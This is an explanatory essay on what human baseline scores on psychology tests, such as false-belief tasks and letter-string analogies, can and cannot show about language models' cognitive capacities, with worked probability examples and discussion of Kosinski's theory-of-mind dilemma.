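# Human performance as evidence about the cognitive capacities of language models

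## Scores, capacities and the tests that connect them

Large language models are computer programs, trained on large collections of text, that respond to written questions and instructions. To find out what these models can do, researchers often borrow tests from psychology and education, such as puzzles, short stories followed by a question, and school arithmetic. They give the same items to a model and a sample of people, compare the scores, and draw a broader conclusion, for instance that the model can reason by analogy, or that it can't work out what a character in a story believes. Whether the scores support such a conclusion depends on what the test measures in people and whether it measures the same thing in a model.

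The same score can lead readers to opposite conclusions about a model, depending on which people it is compared with. In *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can?*, Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2024) gave letter puzzles to 62 adults, 42 children aged seven to nine, and several language models. On the five puzzles in the ordinary Latin alphabet, the adults got 88% right on average, the children 62%, and Meta's Llama-3.1 405B 79%. Someone told only that the model did worse than adults would probably conclude that it can't reason by analogy, while someone told only that it did better than children would probably conclude that it can. The people a model is compared with are the reference group, and their average score (here 88% or 62%) is the human baseline.

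The easiest puzzles of this kind no longer require a model as large as Llama-3.1, which came out in 2024. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) reports that two small models, one about a hundredth the size of Llama-3.1, largely solve them after two worked examples.

### Constructs, tasks and validity

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a system can multiply. She can't observe the ability directly, so she needs a task that should draw on it, such as finding the product of two three-digit numbers. She writes a thousand items like "Calculate 417 × 386" and counts the correct answers. The score describes the system's performance, meaning what it does on a given test, on a given occasion, under given conditions. The score also depends on how she marks the answers. A system whose every answer is too large by one would score zero, but would look almost perfect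 if she measured the average distance from the right answer. She wants to use the score to learn about a capacity, an underlying ability that a system can use across many tasks, such as multiplying four-digit numbers, working out the price of 24 chairs or finding the area of a field.

Psychologists call the capacity that a test is meant to measure a construct. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) defines a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". The definition covers only people, a limit that nobody had reason to dwell on in 1955.

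Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a test score as a measure of a construct. Cronbach and Meehl showed how such evidence builds up with an invented test, X. Scores on X correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed an exam. Saying that X measures proneness to anxiety goes beyond that correlation and makes a claim about a construct. X might instead measure academic ambition, if ambitious students sweat over exams. But X also correlates at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a student is and at 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, and hardly at all with social class or career aims, so ambition looks like a poor explanation.

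The evidence connecting test scores to capacities comes from people, including a teacher's evidence that a pupil who does well on a sheet of sums can multiply. Millière and Buckner (2024) point out in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* that a test's validity depends on background assumptions about the test-takers, so a test that is well validated for people may not be valid for a language model.

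A test score commonly misrepresents a capacity for one of two reasons. One is an auxiliary demand, something the test requires that is not part of the capacity it is supposed to measure. A multiplication test written as word problems also requires reading, and one taken without paper requires a good memory for partial products. The other is a shortcut, a way to reach the right answer without using the capacity, such as recalling a similar item. Shortcuts matter a great deal for language models because their training text may contain the test and its answers.

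The standard remedy for shortcuts is to use altered items, which are questions changed so that a test-taker with the capacity should still solve them but one relying on the shortcut should not. When auxiliary demands are harder on either people or models, the standard remedy is to use matched conditions, in which researchers try to make those demands comparable for both.

### Competence and performance

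In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax*, Chomsky (1965) separated competence, a speaker's knowledge of the language, from performance, the use of language in concrete situations. A linguist who treated every false start, slip and change of plan in real speech as a fact about the speaker's grammar would get the grammar wrong. Chomsky also gave examples of sentences that the rules of English allow but readers stumble over, such as one that begins "the man who the boy who the students recognized pointed out". He argued that this difficulty comes from factors outside the grammar, such as limited memory. Writers on language models now use "competence" for almost any capacity behind a score.

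A test score can overstate or understate what someone knows. A student who cheats can pass an exam without knowing the material, and an anxious student who knows it can fail. Millière and Rathkopf (2024) use both examples in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, and criticise research on language models for focusing almost exclusively on the first. They define performance as how closely a system's behaviour meets some standard of success on a task, and competence as the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. This definition of competence doesn't require knowledge, which is their answer to the objection that a program doesn't "know" anything and so can't have competence in Chomsky's sense.

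If a defender can blame every failure on conditions that were less than ideal, then no failure counts against the capacity. Millière and Buckner see the same danger in research on people. They say a claim that some outside limit caused a failure needs its own evidence, which psychologists and linguists have seldom provided. They add that many cognitive scientists doubt the distinction between competence and performance is as absolute as Chomsky's followers made it.

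An example from Millière and Rathkopf illustrates what good evidence would look like. A student fails a mathematics problem in her head but solves it as soon as she gets pen and paper. Nobody taught her any mathematics in between, so the earlier failure is weak evidence that she lacked the ability. If she had also failed with pen and paper, limited memory would have been a much less plausible explanation.

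### The false-belief task and the letter-string analogy

Much of the argument about models and people depends on two kinds of test. One is the false-belief task, which measures theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe, want or intend. In *Does the autistic child have a "theory of mind"?*, Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith (1985) used a version with puppets to test their prediction that autistic children lack this ability. In the scene, as Leslie (2000) describes it, Sally puts a marble in a basket, covers it and leaves. While she is gone, Anne moves the marble to a box. The test question is where Sally will look for the marble when she comes back.

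The right answer is the basket. A child is meant to reach it by combining Sally's wish for the marble with her belief, now false, about where it is. The belief has to be false because, if Anne had left the marble alone, a child could answer "the basket" just by remembering where the marble was, without considering what Sally believes. Children can solve the standard scene by about the age of four, according to Leslie (1994).

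Even a play this short requires the child to follow the events, remember two hiding places and understand the question. The Transmitter's *1985 paper on the theory of mind* describes a control task that Debbie Zaitchik introduced in 1990 to address this problem. Sally takes a Polaroid photograph of a ball in its original place, Anne moves the ball, and the child has to predict where the ball will be in the picture. This story is about as hard to follow, but the child doesn't have to reason about anyone's beliefs. A child who fails both tasks may just find such stories difficult.

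Researchers usually present the scene to a language model as a short text. The version in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) ends by asking where the object really is and where Sally will look for it. A wrong answer to the first, easier question can show that the model has not kept track of the events. A common variant uses a misleading label instead of a moved object. Sam finds a closed bag of popcorn marked "chocolate" and reads the label, and the model has to complete a sentence about what Sam thinks is inside.

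The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter proposed letter-string analogies as a small domain for studying analogy, where solvers need to know little beyond the order of the alphabet. In a typical item, the solver sees abc change to abd and must decide how pqrs should change. Most people say pqrt, because they see that the last letter moved one step forward. The puzzles that Stevenson and colleagues gave to children used only simple changes: a step or two forward in the alphabet, one step back, or a repeated letter.

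Another defensible answer is pqrd, which follows the literal rule "replace the last letter with d". Stevenson and colleagues count pqrt as correct because people tend to prefer it. *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) notes that Webb, Holyoak and Lu's 2023 study of GPT-3 relied on the researchers' own intuitions about which answer showed abstract analogical reasoning. Human preferences help determine the correct answer to a letter-string problem, whereas arithmetic alone determines the answer to 417 × 386. A model that consistently applied the literal rule would score badly, but its low score would have little to do with an inability to find rules.

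A total score also doesn't show where the errors fall. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* counts an answer as right only if all three of its letters are right. On items whose first letter moves one step back, one of its two models, a version of Google's Gemma, got the first letter right 23.6% of the time after two examples, but always got the third letter right, which doesn't change. The score for whole answers would be low and wouldn't show that the model had copied the third letter perfectly.

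### What it means to have a capacity

People who disagree about whether a model "has" theory of mind may still agree on the test results. Hu and colleagues trace much of the dispute to two meanings of the phrase, which they call behaviour-matching and computation-matching. Behaviour-matching means that the model gives the answers that people give. Computation-matching means that it also reaches those answers by the computation that people use.

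They put the difference in symbols. Let A be an action that someone observes, such as Sally walking to the basket, and M the mental state that a person infers from it. The person's mind carries out some computation f, so that f(A) = M. A model given the same A produces its own answer M′ by its own computation f′. Behaviour-matching requires M = M′, and computation-matching requires f = f′. If the computations are the same then the answers will be too, but the reverse doesn't hold, since many different computations can produce the same answers. (Some psychologists mean something narrower still by "theory of mind": that f consists of a theory of how beliefs and desires lead to action, which the observer runs backwards.)

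A program can match a person's score on a multiplication test without having the same capacity. There are 900 three-digit numbers, so a table with 810,000 entries holds every product that the researcher's test could include. A program that only looked answers up in this table would get all thousand items right, as a flawless human calculator would, but it could not multiply four-digit numbers. People also do some looking up, as Hu and colleagues concede, but they combine the products they memorized from the times tables by a procedure that works for numbers of any length.

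Hu and colleagues think that tests of theory of mind should target the computation. Millière and Rathkopf would also reject the lookup table, but their reason is that it can't handle new cases. They look for a general and flexible method, and see no reason why it should be the human one. The two views differ on a program that multiplies by repeated doubling and adding, which is slow by hand but works for whole numbers of any size. The program can multiply by Millière and Rathkopf's standard, but on a strict reading of f = f′ it doesn't do what people do. Hu and colleagues admit, however, that it is unclear how alike two computations must be to count as the same.

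What human scores can show about a model's capacity depends heavily on how that capacity is defined. Scores give direct evidence of whether a model's answers match people's on the items in the test. They give only indirect evidence of how the model produced those answers, or how it would respond to items that nobody has tried.

### From scores to capacities

Three inferences from human comparisons recur in the literature, and each needs an assumption that the scores don't supply.

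To infer that a language model has a capacity because it scores as well as people, one has to assume that the scores arise in a similar enough way in both. The statistical concept of measurement invariance makes this assumption precise. Hu and colleagues discuss a study by Michal Kosinski in which GPT-4, a model from 2023, solved 75% of a set of false-belief tasks, about as many as six-year-olds. Kosinski concluded that either theory of mind had emerged in language models or the classic tasks don't measure it in people. Hu and colleagues object by analogy with the mirror test, in which a child or an animal with a red dot on its forehead sees its reflection, and touching the forehead counts as a sign of self-recognition. A robot programmed to raise its arm to its forehead whenever a red dot comes into view would pass without recognising itself, but the test could still be a good one for children.

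A model that does worse than people on a test may still have the capacity being tested, just as an anxious student can fail an exam on material they know. To conclude that the model lacks the capacity, someone has to show that nothing else in the test held it back. Recent visual tests have produced many results where models do worse than people. *BabyVision* (2026) found that the best model it tested, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, remained about 20% behind six-year-olds in a pilot study of visual puzzles. *LEVANTE-bench* (Tan, Cardinal and colleagues, 2026) compared models that handle both images and text with 1,547 children aged five to twelve. All the models scored close to chance on mental rotation, which requires telling a turned shape from its mirror image.

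*The model does better than people, so it has more of the capacity.* In the same study, GPT 5.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro made no errors on the mathematics items kept for analysis. In *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van Dijk and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-family models often outscored children aged seven to ten on advanced theory-of-mind tests. Millière and Buckner note that language models soon passed the human baseline on tests of "language understanding". If taken at face value, this reasoning would mean that the models understood language better than the people who wrote the tests, even though they still made plain mistakes elsewhere.

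Inferring that a model has more of a capacity than humans because it scores higher requires every assumption needed to infer equal capacity from equal scores. It also requires that extra points at the top of the scale reflect extra capacity, which they often don't. Suppose a careful adult gets 940 of a thousand multiplication problems right and a pocket calculator gets them all. The adult probably missed the other sixty through slips in carrying. The difference in scores measures how often she slips, and she may understand multiplication as well as anyone.

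## Theory: what a human test score shows about a human and about a model

When a teacher concludes from a sheet of correct three-digit multiplications that a pupil can multiply, she also relies on what she knows about pupils. No child has memorised all the possible answers, so a child who gets them right has almost certainly worked them out. Children learn a procedure that works for longer numbers too, so a child who can multiply three-digit numbers can usually multiply four-digit ones. Children who can do these calculations can usually also use multiplication in everyday problems.

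The argument from validity is that a score supports a claim about a person's capacity only when combined with background facts about how people learn, what they can memorise and which abilities tend to occur together. Psychologists and teachers have good evidence for those facts, but nobody has established the matching facts for language models. At least one is doubtful, since a computer can store far more answers than a child can. So a score that supports a claim about a person doesn't, by itself, support the same claim about a model. The model may still have the capacity, but anyone who claims it does has to establish the missing facts.

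Millière and Buckner list reasons for crediting people with theory of mind that don't depend on any single test: it appears early in life, applies specifically to agents, and can vary independently of general intelligence. A child's correct answer about Sally's marble adds to that evidence, but there is no such evidence for models. Millière and Buckner suggest that claims about theory of mind in models might need something similar.

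*Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) describes two reasons a human test score may not support the same conclusion about a model. The first, population mismatch, is that test developers work out what a score means by studying a particular population, such as English-speaking adults aged 18 to 89, and a language model doesn't belong to it. The second, construct mismatch, is that a model may have no trait corresponding to the one the test measures in people, because having a body and living among other people shape human traits. Researchers could in principle address a population mismatch by repeating the validation work on models, but this wouldn't resolve a construct mismatch, because the model would have no corresponding trait for the test to measure.

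*Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025), a study of tests for sexism, racism and morality, likewise concludes that researchers must establish a test's quality for models before interpreting the scores. According to *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), many researchers skip this step. They conclude that a model understands minds when it answers questions about what characters believe, because the test appears to measure that understanding.

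### What a pass or a fail is worth

An invented example shows how much the background facts matter. Suppose 100 of 200 people have a certain capacity, so a randomly chosen person has it with probability 0.5. All 200 take a test, and 90 of those with the capacity pass, as do 10 of those without it. Of the 100 people who pass, 90 have the capacity, so a pass raises the probability to 0.90. Of the 100 who fail, 10 have it, so a fail lowers the probability to 0.10.

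If 200 models, again split evenly, take the same test, shortcuts might let 60 of the 100 models without the capacity pass, while 90 of the 100 capable models pass as before. Of the 150 models that pass, 90 have the capacity, so the probability that a passing model has it is 0.60. If there are no such shortcuts but auxiliary demands make the test harder for the capable models, only 50 of them might pass, along with 10 of the others. Of the 140 models that fail, 50 have the capacity, so the probability that a failing model has it is about 0.36.

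| Test-takers (invented figures) | Pass rate with the capacity | Pass rate without it | Probability after a pass | Probability after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 90% | 10% | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Models using shortcuts | 90% | 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Models held back by auxiliary demands | 50% | 10% | 0.83 | 0.36 |

The items and the marking are the same in every row. Shortcuts mainly weaken a pass as evidence that the test-taker has the capacity, whereas auxiliary demands mainly weaken a fail as evidence that the capacity is missing. Showing that a test is full of shortcuts therefore gives little reason to discount a model's failure on it.

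The strength of a pass as evidence depends on the ratio between the pass rate of those who have the capacity and the pass rate of those who lack it. For people the ratio is 90 to 10, so a pass multiplies the odds that someone has the capacity by nine. For models using shortcuts it is 90 to 60, so a pass multiplies the odds by only one and a half. Real models take shortcuts and struggle with auxiliary demands, but nobody knows their true pass rates. Measuring those rates directly would require a sample of models already known to have or lack the capacity, which is what the test was meant to find out.

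The conclusion also depends on how likely the capacity seemed before the test. Someone who initially gave a model a 0.1 chance of having the capacity would raise that to 0.5 after a pass if the human rates applied, but only to about 0.14 if shortcuts were as common as in the table. Two people who agree completely about a test and its result can therefore still disagree about whether the model has the capacity.

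### Reversed inferences and stopped clocks

*On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks* (Guest and Martin, 2023) raises a different objection, based on logic. Guest and Martin found that researchers who argue from artificial neural networks to the brain commonly assume that if a network's output correlates with human behaviour or brain activity, then the network does what humans do. These researchers then observe a correlation and conclude that the network does what humans do. Guest and Martin think this assumption is the wrong way round, and that researchers are only entitled to assume that if a network does what humans do, its output will correlate with theirs. Reasoning back from the correlation to what the network does is a fallacy called affirming the consequent.

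They also point out that researchers don't apply the pattern consistently. If matching output always went with doing what humans do, a clear mismatch should show that a network is unlike a human. Pixel changes too small for people to see can make a network label a photograph of a panda as a gibbon. But researchers usually respond by proposing changes to the network or its training, and seldom conclude that networks of this kind are unlike people.

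Leivada, Dentella and Günther (2024) applied the objection to language models in *Evaluating the Language Abilities of Large Language Models vs. Humans*, which disputed another team's claim that models of the GPT-3 generation match human judgements of grammar. They wrote that a clock that shows the right time may not work, because even a stopped clock is sometimes right. They also cautioned that a model that does badly on one task won't necessarily do badly on others.

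A correct reading can be very good evidence that a clock works, even though the clock example shows that it isn't proof. Suppose half the clocks in a shop run perfectly and the other half have stopped, each at a random minute. A customer glances at one and finds it right to the minute. A stopped twelve-hour clock had a 1 in 720 chance of passing that check, so the odds are now 720 to 1 that this one works, and she commits no fallacy in concluding that it does unless she claims to be certain.

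Now suppose the shopkeeper knew that she would come at noon and set all the stopped clocks to twelve. She then learns nothing from a correct reading at noon, because working and stopped clocks would all show twelve. A model whose training text contained the test and its answers may be like these clocks. In that case the objection has merit because of how this model could have passed, not because of the order of the "if" sentence.

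Guest and Martin say in a footnote that they don't recommend applying the rules of deduction to problems of induction, but elsewhere in the paper they say that probabilistic inference is subject to the same constraints. That second claim is too strong for claims about capacity, because if everything with a capacity passes a test and some things without it fail, a pass makes the capacity more likely.

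They were writing about mechanism, where the objection is much harder to answer. They imagine two clocks that look the same from outside, one with clockwork inside and the other with digital electronics. Checking the time on both, however often, would show that both keep time but not which one is clockwork. In Hu and colleagues' terms, matching answers can be excellent evidence of behaviour-matching and no evidence of computation-matching. Errors may be more informative, since a clockwork clock slows down as its spring unwinds and a digital one doesn't. *From Prompts to Constructs* cites error patterns in language models that differ markedly from people's as a sign that the two work differently.

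### Whether behaviour counts without a theory

Some sceptics go further than the argument from validity and hold that a model's behaviour is no evidence of a capacity unless we already have some theoretical reason to expect that capacity. They worry that people attribute minds too readily. The usual example is ELIZA, a simple 1960s program that imitated a therapist and to which some of its users became attached. Rushing (2024), in *AI Safety Collides with the Overattribution Bias*, calls the sceptics' rule the overattribution heuristic. He finds it in work by the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, who think models lack symbol grounding, a connection between words and the things they refer to, and in work by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who thinks networks lack the right kind of internal symbols.

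The rule is wrong if it means that a pass never counts in favour of a capacity while a fail always counts against it. If a fail would lower someone's estimate of the probability that the capacity is present, a pass must raise it. Otherwise the estimate was too high before the test.

Rushing therefore gives the sceptics a better version. Let H be the hypothesis that a system has the capacity, E the event that it passes the test, and A the fact that it has the theoretical feature, such as symbol grounding. The rule then makes four claims:

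- Pr(H | E) = Pr(H). Taken alone, a pass leaves the probability of the capacity unchanged.
- Pr(H | E, A) > Pr(H | A). In a system with the feature, a pass makes the capacity more likely.
- Pr(H | not E, not A) < Pr(H | not A). In a system without the feature, a fail makes the capacity less likely.
- Pr(H | E, A) > Pr(H | E). Among systems that pass, learning that one has the feature makes the capacity more likely.

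Each claim sounds reasonable, but together they imply that a system is more likely to have the feature if it fails the test than if it passes (Pr(A | not E) > Pr(A | E)).

Another set of invented numbers shows why. Suppose that among systems with symbol grounding, 80% of those that pass and 60% of those that fail have the capacity, and that among systems without it, the figures are 30% and 10%. The capacity is then more common after a pass in both groups. But the rule requires the capacity to be equally common overall among systems that pass and systems that fail, say 40%. The passing systems average 40% only if a fifth of them have symbol grounding, and the failing systems only if three fifths do. A system that failed would therefore be three times as likely to have symbol grounding as one that passed.

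Rushing writes that this rule makes a trash can a better candidate for symbol grounding when it fails to answer a question, and an undergraduate a worse one when she answers it. The sceptics believe that the feature helps to produce the capacity and that the capacity helps to produce the behaviour, so they should take a pass as evidence of the feature. Rushing gives up the claim that a pass is no evidence, because he finds that dropping any of the last three claims instead has equally odd results.

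A sceptic might make the weaker claim that a pass is *very little* evidence. Rushing thinks this leads to a dilemma. If a pass raises the probability of the capacity by a small amount ε, then the probability after a pass exceeds the probability after a fail by ε divided by the chance of failing. If that gap is close to zero, he argues, the absurd result returns in most cases. If it isn't, failing must be very rare, which would make writing poems and solving mathematics problems commonplace.

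This second objection is weaker, because a sceptic who thinks the feature is rare can escape it. Suppose half of all systems pass, and she thinks that 2% of those that pass and 1% of those that fail have the feature. Among systems with the feature, 90% of those that pass and 10% of those that fail have the capacity. Among systems without it, practically none do. A pass then raises the probability of the capacity only from about 1% to about 2%, and it also makes the feature more likely, as it should. But a system that passes is still roughly eighteen times as likely to have the capacity as one that fails. Her doubt comes from the low probability she started with, which she would need to defend.

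Rushing advises listing the ways a system might produce the behaviour, judging how probable each one is, and asking how likely a pass would be under each. This amounts to estimating the pass rates in the table. It can also change the theories themselves, because if a model lies convincingly and the leading account of cognition implies that it couldn't, that account becomes less credible. The argument from validity is compatible with all of this. On that argument, the pass rates for models are unknown, whereas using the overattribution heuristic means treating a pass as worthless before anyone has measured those rates.

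### The case for judging models by their behaviour

People infer what others understand from what they say and do, because they cannot observe it directly, and they are usually right. In *The Mimicry Trap* (2026), Gilestro, who studies insect behaviour at Imperial College London, argues that we should judge models the same way. Many of his examples come from animals, including a 2017 experiment in which bumblebees watched a demonstrator roll a ball to a target for a sugar reward. When the demonstrator was gone, the bees rolled the nearest ball instead of the more distant one they had seen it move, so they had learned something more general than a movement to copy. The experiment counts as evidence about what bees can learn even though a bee's brain has only about a million neurons and is very unlike a human one. Gilestro writes that a computer's behaviour should also count as evidence, though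 not as proof.

The case becomes stronger when a model passes many different tests. Suppose it passes five, each with the pass rates given above for models using shortcuts. One pass raised the probability from 0.5 to only 0.60. If the shortcuts are unrelated, so that success with one makes success with another neither more nor less likely, five passes raise the probability to 0.88. If one shortcut works on all five tests, and any model that passes one of them passes them all, five passes raise it only to 0.60, the same as one. A sceptic who attributes a long run of passes to shortcuts has to find either one that works on every test or a separate one for each.

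Gilestro also asks sceptics at what point, if models go on improving, they would accept that this is no longer mimicry. He requires the answer to describe a test that someone could run and that would count as evidence of intelligence if a person or an animal passed it. He also requires the sceptic to commit to the test before seeing the results. A sceptic who can't give such an answer, he argues, isn't responding to evidence. In the terms used above, she has started from a probability of zero, which no ratio of pass rates can raise.

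Gilestro's historical example is Phillis Wheatley, an enslaved African woman in Boston whose poems were so accomplished that printers refused to believe she had written them. In 1772 eighteen prominent men questioned her and signed a statement that the poems were hers. Thomas Jefferson later wrote that religion had produced a Phillis Wheatley but "could not produce a poet". Gilestro says no poem could have changed Jefferson's mind. He adds that he is comparing only the form of the mistake, and that the wrongs done to enslaved people have no counterpart in disputes about software.

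Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025) make a related demand for equal standards in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*. They argue that people also rely on memory in tasks meant to test reasoning, so critics, who often say that a model has merely memorised patterns, need to show how much the model relied on memory and why that rules out cognition. They defend the possibility of cognition in a broad sense, which need not resemble the human kind.

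These arguments make it hard to dismiss a model's behaviour outright, but they don't solve the problem raised in the argument from validity. Someone who judges a stranger by her behaviour knows that the stranger is a person, and so knows roughly what she could have memorised and how she probably learned. With bees, researchers know much less, and they make up for it with controls. The nearer ball mattered because a bee that was only copying would have gone to the other one. Holding models to the same standard as bees means testing them with controls of this kind.

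Gilestro largely accepts this. He considers checking for leaked test items a routine part of testing models, and objects only to critics who cite leakage against every result without asking whether the researchers checked for it. He also imagines the same language model arriving on an alien probe, with no record of how it was made. He suspects that many readers would be more willing to call that model intelligent, but he grants that a system's history is real evidence about what it does. For example, if a model's training text was full of false-belief stories, it is more likely to pass a false-belief test without theory of mind.

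Gilestro's question also applies to people who credit models with human capacities. Someone who blames every failure on the wording of the test should say in advance which failure she would accept as evidence that the model lacks the capacity.

### Kosinski's dilemma

Kosinski (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, starts from the fact that researchers treat success on false-belief tasks as evidence of theory of mind in humans. He then poses a dilemma about GPT-4's success on them: either language models have theory of mind or the tasks never measured it in people. Much of the dilemma's appeal comes from the demand for equal standards, because it seems unfair to accept a child's answers as evidence and reject the same answers from a model.

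The dilemma leaves out the possibility that a test measures a capacity in one group and not in another. Hu and colleagues' robot was programmed to pass the mirror test. It could pass without recognising itself, and the test could still measure self-recognition in children. The table allows for this possibility, since passing the same set of items makes the probability 0.90 for a person and 0.60 for a model. It is fair to treat identical answers differently when people and models probably arrive at them in different ways.

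The reply shows only that GPT-4 could be like the robot. The engineer knew about the mirror test and wrote a rule that responds to any red dot, so the robot would also respond to a dot on a wall, which would reveal the trick. Nobody wrote a rule of that kind for GPT-4. Kosinski also tried to rule out the simplest tricks by using newly written stories, reversed versions of each, and controls in which the character knows the truth. In one control, Sam looks inside the bag of popcorn before she reads the label "chocolate", so a model that always answered with the label would get it wrong. A model solved a task only if it answered all 16 of the task's questions correctly.

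An earlier version of the study lacked these controls, and Millière and Buckner report that it found GPT-3 performed as well as nine-year-olds. In the revised version, the best GPT-3 model solved 20% of the tasks, though part of the drop may be due to stricter scoring rather than the controls. Even so, someone could have used the first result to pose the same dilemma about GPT-3, and a better test would have removed much of the reason for it without giving any reason to doubt the children's abilities.

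Kosinski expected readers to be sceptical and said that they should be. He also thought that machines that behave as if they had theory of mind would be important whether or not they had it, and noted that Alan Turing saw no practical difference between the two. There may be no practical difference on stories like those in the test, but whether there is one on a new kind of story depends on how the model got its answers, because a trick that works on one kind of story may fail on another.

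## Theory: why adults and children give conflicting verdicts on the same score

Kosinski's dilemma depends on his choice to compare GPT-4 with six-year-olds. Psychologists generally agree that six-year-olds understand false beliefs, so a model that solves as many tasks arguably understands them too. Adults would presumably get almost everything right on such simple stories, so a score of 75% looks like a failure compared with theirs.

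A hypothetical test illustrates the conflict. It has 100 stories, longer and more complicated than the one about Sally's marble, each followed by a question about what a character believes, with two possible answers. Adults average 95%, seven-year-olds 70% and three-year-olds 20%. A language model gets 80%. Two readers accept all these scores but reach opposite conclusions. One concludes that the model lacks theory of mind because it did worse than adults. The other concludes that it must have theory of mind because it did better than seven-year-olds, who have it.

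The literature seems to have no settled name for this conflict, but "the adult-versus-child inference problem" describes it. Psychologists and philosophers have made most of the relevant points, some about children and some about models, but apparently nobody has combined them into a single argument.

### What each verdict assumes

The first reader assumes that anyone who scores below the adult average lacks the capacity. If that were true, seven-year-olds, who score 25 points below that average, would lack theory of mind, which almost no psychologist believes. Adults who score 90% on a bad day would lack it too.

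She could say that the rule applies only to models. But then she needs a reason to treat models differently, such as evidence that they use shortcuts, and her conclusion would depend on that reason instead of the adults' score. She could also make the weaker claim that the model has *less* theory of mind than adults. That is more plausible, but by the same reasoning the model has more than seven-year-olds, so she can no longer say that it has none.

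Her best reply is that the test measures something seven-year-olds lack. "Theory of mind" covers both the simple understanding that Sally can be wrong and the ability to follow what one person thinks another person wants a third to believe, which keeps developing into early adulthood. If the invented test measures only the harder ability, the seven-year-olds' failure doesn't count against it. But then a model's failure doesn't show whether the model understands that Sally can be wrong.

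Psychologists credit seven-year-olds with theory of mind because of evidence other than their 70% average on this test. That average is ambiguous. Each question has two possible answers, so guessing gets half of them right, and an average of 70% could mean that 40% of the children understood every story and the other 60% guessed throughout. It could also mean that every child understood most of the stories but couldn't follow the rest. The second reader assumes that the children are credited because of this score, but a higher score from a model doesn't supply the other evidence.

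Both readers treat an average as a pass mark. The 95% and 70% figures are the average scores of two groups of people, and nobody chose either as the score at which the capacity begins.

### When the model beats the adults

Suppose a later model scores 98%, higher than both adults and children. The two readers now agree, but their agreement adds little evidence because both rely on the same score, and a shortcut that lets a model outscore adults will also let it outscore seven-year-olds.

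The model made two mistakes and the average adult made five. The model may be better at working out what people believe. It may also be no better at this, and the adults may have made more mistakes because they forgot who had left the room or lost interest by the sixtieth story. Or the model may have picked up a pattern in how people write such stories, for instance that the right answer is usually the place mentioned first.

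Researchers can test whether memory matters by leaving the story in front of the adults while they answer. If their average rises to 98%, the model's advantage came from not forgetting. Street, Siy and colleagues (2024) included a check of this kind in *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*, which tested nested beliefs, such as what one character thinks another knows. Some adults answered from memory while others could still see the story, and the difference had no significant effect on their scores. Forgetting therefore doesn't seem to have held adults back much on that test, though lapses of attention still could have.

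If the model is better at reasoning about beliefs, its lead should grow as the questions involve more layers of beliefs about beliefs. A lead of about three questions in a hundred at every level of difficulty would suggest instead that the model avoids careless slips.

A very high score can be a reason to ask whether a model has seen the answer key. Suppose the key is wrong on four of the 100 questions. Someone who understood every story perfectly would score 96%. A model that scores 98% must have given the key's wrong answer on at least two of those four questions.

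On some tests, the only right answer is what adults do. Pearl and Forsythe (2026), in *Learning to be inaccurate like an adult*, studied how Spanish-speaking children interpret pronouns. They give an English example, "Lisa hugged Iona and then she took a nap", and suppose that adults take "she" to mean Lisa 80% of the time. A model that chose Lisa 98% of the time would be more consistent than adults but less like them. Pearl and Forsythe also imagine a child who chooses Lisa 60% of the time. The child may have learned the wrong probability, or learned the right one but had trouble using it, and we can't tell which from the 60% alone.

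### Why psychologists credit children with theory of mind

The evidence about children is much richer than any one score. *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development* (Wellman, Cross and Watson, 2001) pooled the results of false-belief tasks from 77 reports, covering 178 studies and 591 conditions. At two and a half, children gave the wrong answer more than 80% of the time. At 44 months they were right half the time, and from about age four they did reliably better than chance.

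Up to about 41 months, children did reliably worse than chance. A child who didn't understand the question would guess and be right about half the time, but these children usually said that the character would look where the object really was. The invented three-year-olds, who score 20%, make the same kind of systematic mistake.

The result also holds across many versions of the task. It made no significant difference whether the object had moved or a box had unexpected contents, whether the character was a doll, a drawing or a real person, or whether the question asked what the character would think, say or do. In one version, the question is about the child's own earlier belief. She says that a crayon box will have crayons in it, opens it and finds sweets, and is then asked what she thought was inside before she looked. Young children got this wrong about as often as questions about someone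 else, so their difficulty can't just be in following a story about a stranger.

Understanding of other minds also develops in a fairly regular order. Wellman and Liu, in *Scaling of Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2004), tested 75 children aged from almost three to six and a half on seven tasks. The scale that came out of this work has five steps, and studies of hundreds of preschoolers in North America and Europe have found the same order of difficulty, from easiest to hardest:

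1. Two people can want different things.
2. Two people can believe different things about the same situation.
3. Someone can be ignorant of a fact that the child knows.
4. Someone can believe something false.
5. Someone can feel one way and look another.

The third kind of evidence concerns why children fail. In the conditions that Wellman and colleagues analysed most closely, children correctly answered 98% of the control questions, such as where the chocolate was now or where the character had put it. They had followed and remembered the story but still gave the wrong answer about the character's belief.

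Children did better if someone had moved the object as a trick, if they had helped to move it themselves, if the object was gone by the time of the question, or if the story drew attention to what the character thought. Each of these changes to the task roughly doubled the odds of a right answer (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong), and the effect was about the same at every age. Wellman and colleagues concluded that children's understanding of belief changes in the preschool years, and that unnecessarily hard tasks don't explain the early failures.

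An effect of this size could change the ranking on the invented test. Presenting the events as a trick multiplied the odds by 1.9. If it did the same here, the three-year-olds would go from 20% to about 32%, still worse than guessing. The seven-year-olds would go from 70% to about 82%, above the model's 80%, even though neither the children nor the model had changed.

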